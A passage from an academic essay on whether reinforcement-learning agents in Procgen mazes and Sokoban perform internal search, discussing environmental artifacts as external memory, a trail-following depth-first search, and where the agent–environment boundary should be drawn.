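An agent can also record what it has done by changing its surroundings. Littman (1994) and Singh and colleagues (1994) wrote about agents' dependence on their past, and more recent work treats the environment as a place to store that past. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some different observation came earlier. Their example is a folded page corner, which shows a reader that she has been at that page before. They prove that if a history of observations contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed without losing any information about what the agent will see next.

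Procgen contains artifacts in this sense. In Heist, the screen shows the keys the player has collected, according to *Procgen Benchmark*, so a displayed key guarantees that the player has been where it lay. In the maze, the mouse's position is an artifact. Only one route leads from the start to any cell, so the mouse must have passed through every cell on the route to its current position. But its position does not show which side branches it tried and gave up, information that a search needs.

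Martin and colleagues tested whether artifacts such as a visible path help agents in a 13×13 grid. Like the maze policy, their agents respond only to the current observation, and they see only the 3×3 cells around them. Linear agents with fewer than 256 weights per action could not reach the goal without a path. When the shortest path was drawn on the floor, they reached it reliably, and an agent with 16 weights collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path.

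These results are weaker evidence about memory than the title suggests. Martin and colleagues measure memory by the number of weights, and a drawing of the shortest path is closer to an answer than to a record of the past. Random paths and scattered landmarks also helped in some cases, probably because they made cells easier to tell apart. The most relevant experiment let the agent leave its own trail, which slowly faded. Average reward was higher with the trail at nearly all sizes, but the benefit met their statistical test for external memory only at 256 weights.

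A trail like this would let a shallow network search the Procgen maze. Suppose the game marked each cell the mouse visited, the marks faded slowly, and the mouse always stepped to the neighbouring cell with the faintest mark, treating unvisited cells as faintest of all. At a junction it would enter an untried branch. At a dead end it would turn round, and because the marks behind it would then be fresher than those ahead, it would return to the junction and try the next exit. This is depth-first search, and it would visit the whole maze in at most 672 steps. The network would only have to compare the brightness of up to four neighbouring cells, which takes very few layers.

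One could train the same 15-layer design with and without such a trail to see whether reinforcement learning finds this rule. If it does, erasing the trail mid-episode should make the mouse re-enter branches it had already rejected.

### Does search in the world count?

The trail-following mouse generates candidates, tests each by where it leads, and drops those that fail. It still does not meet the search criterion, which requires an agent to do this internally, because its network never represents a route.

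One can object that this gives too much importance to where the steps happen. A second mouse could hold a copy of the maze in its network, move a marker through it by the same rule, and set off only once the marker reaches the cheese. The marker visits the same cells in the same order as the first mouse, so the algorithm is the same and only the place where it keeps its data differs.

The line between agent and environment is also partly a matter of convention. Martin and colleagues assign a robot's camera to the environment, since the designer chooses it, and conclude that memory can lie on both sides of the boundary. Similarly, we could treat the recurrent Sokoban agent as feedforward by counting its 19,200 stored numbers as part of the environment. The remaining network would read them, act and write new ones. This relabelling wouldn't change whether the agent plans, so "internal" can't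 simply mean "inside whatever we call the network".

A defender of the criterion can answer that the second mouse rejects a bad route before taking it, while the first has to walk it. In a maze the first mouse wastes only time, but a Sokoban agent that had to try its plans on the board would lose many levels while learning which plans were bad. This is Demski's distinction between selection and control again. Hubinger and colleagues' concern about learned optimizers also depends on it, since a system that can compare outcomes without producing them could pursue its objective where trial and error is impossible.

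Drawing the boundary more widely also counts too much as search. A mouse that wanders at random will eventually find the cheese, and mouse and maze together could then be said to search, although nothing in either represents the cheese as a goal. Martin and colleagues apply three conditions for external memory, drawn from earlier work on slime mould trails: it must benefit the agent's decisions, it must be able to change, and some process must select what is relevant. The mouse's position arguably meets all three, even though it cannot hold a list of rejected branches. A wider criterion would also have to require that the record lets the system avoid candidates it has already eliminated.

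If search requires a record of what has failed, then whether we count the maze as part of the system matters for the mouse that leaves a trail but not for the one in Procgen. The trail and the network together run a search, whether or not we credit the network with it. In the ordinary maze, neither the network nor the floor keeps track of what has failed. The mouse may enter the same dead end five times, with the same probability each time, so counting the maze as part of the system does not turn its wandering into search.
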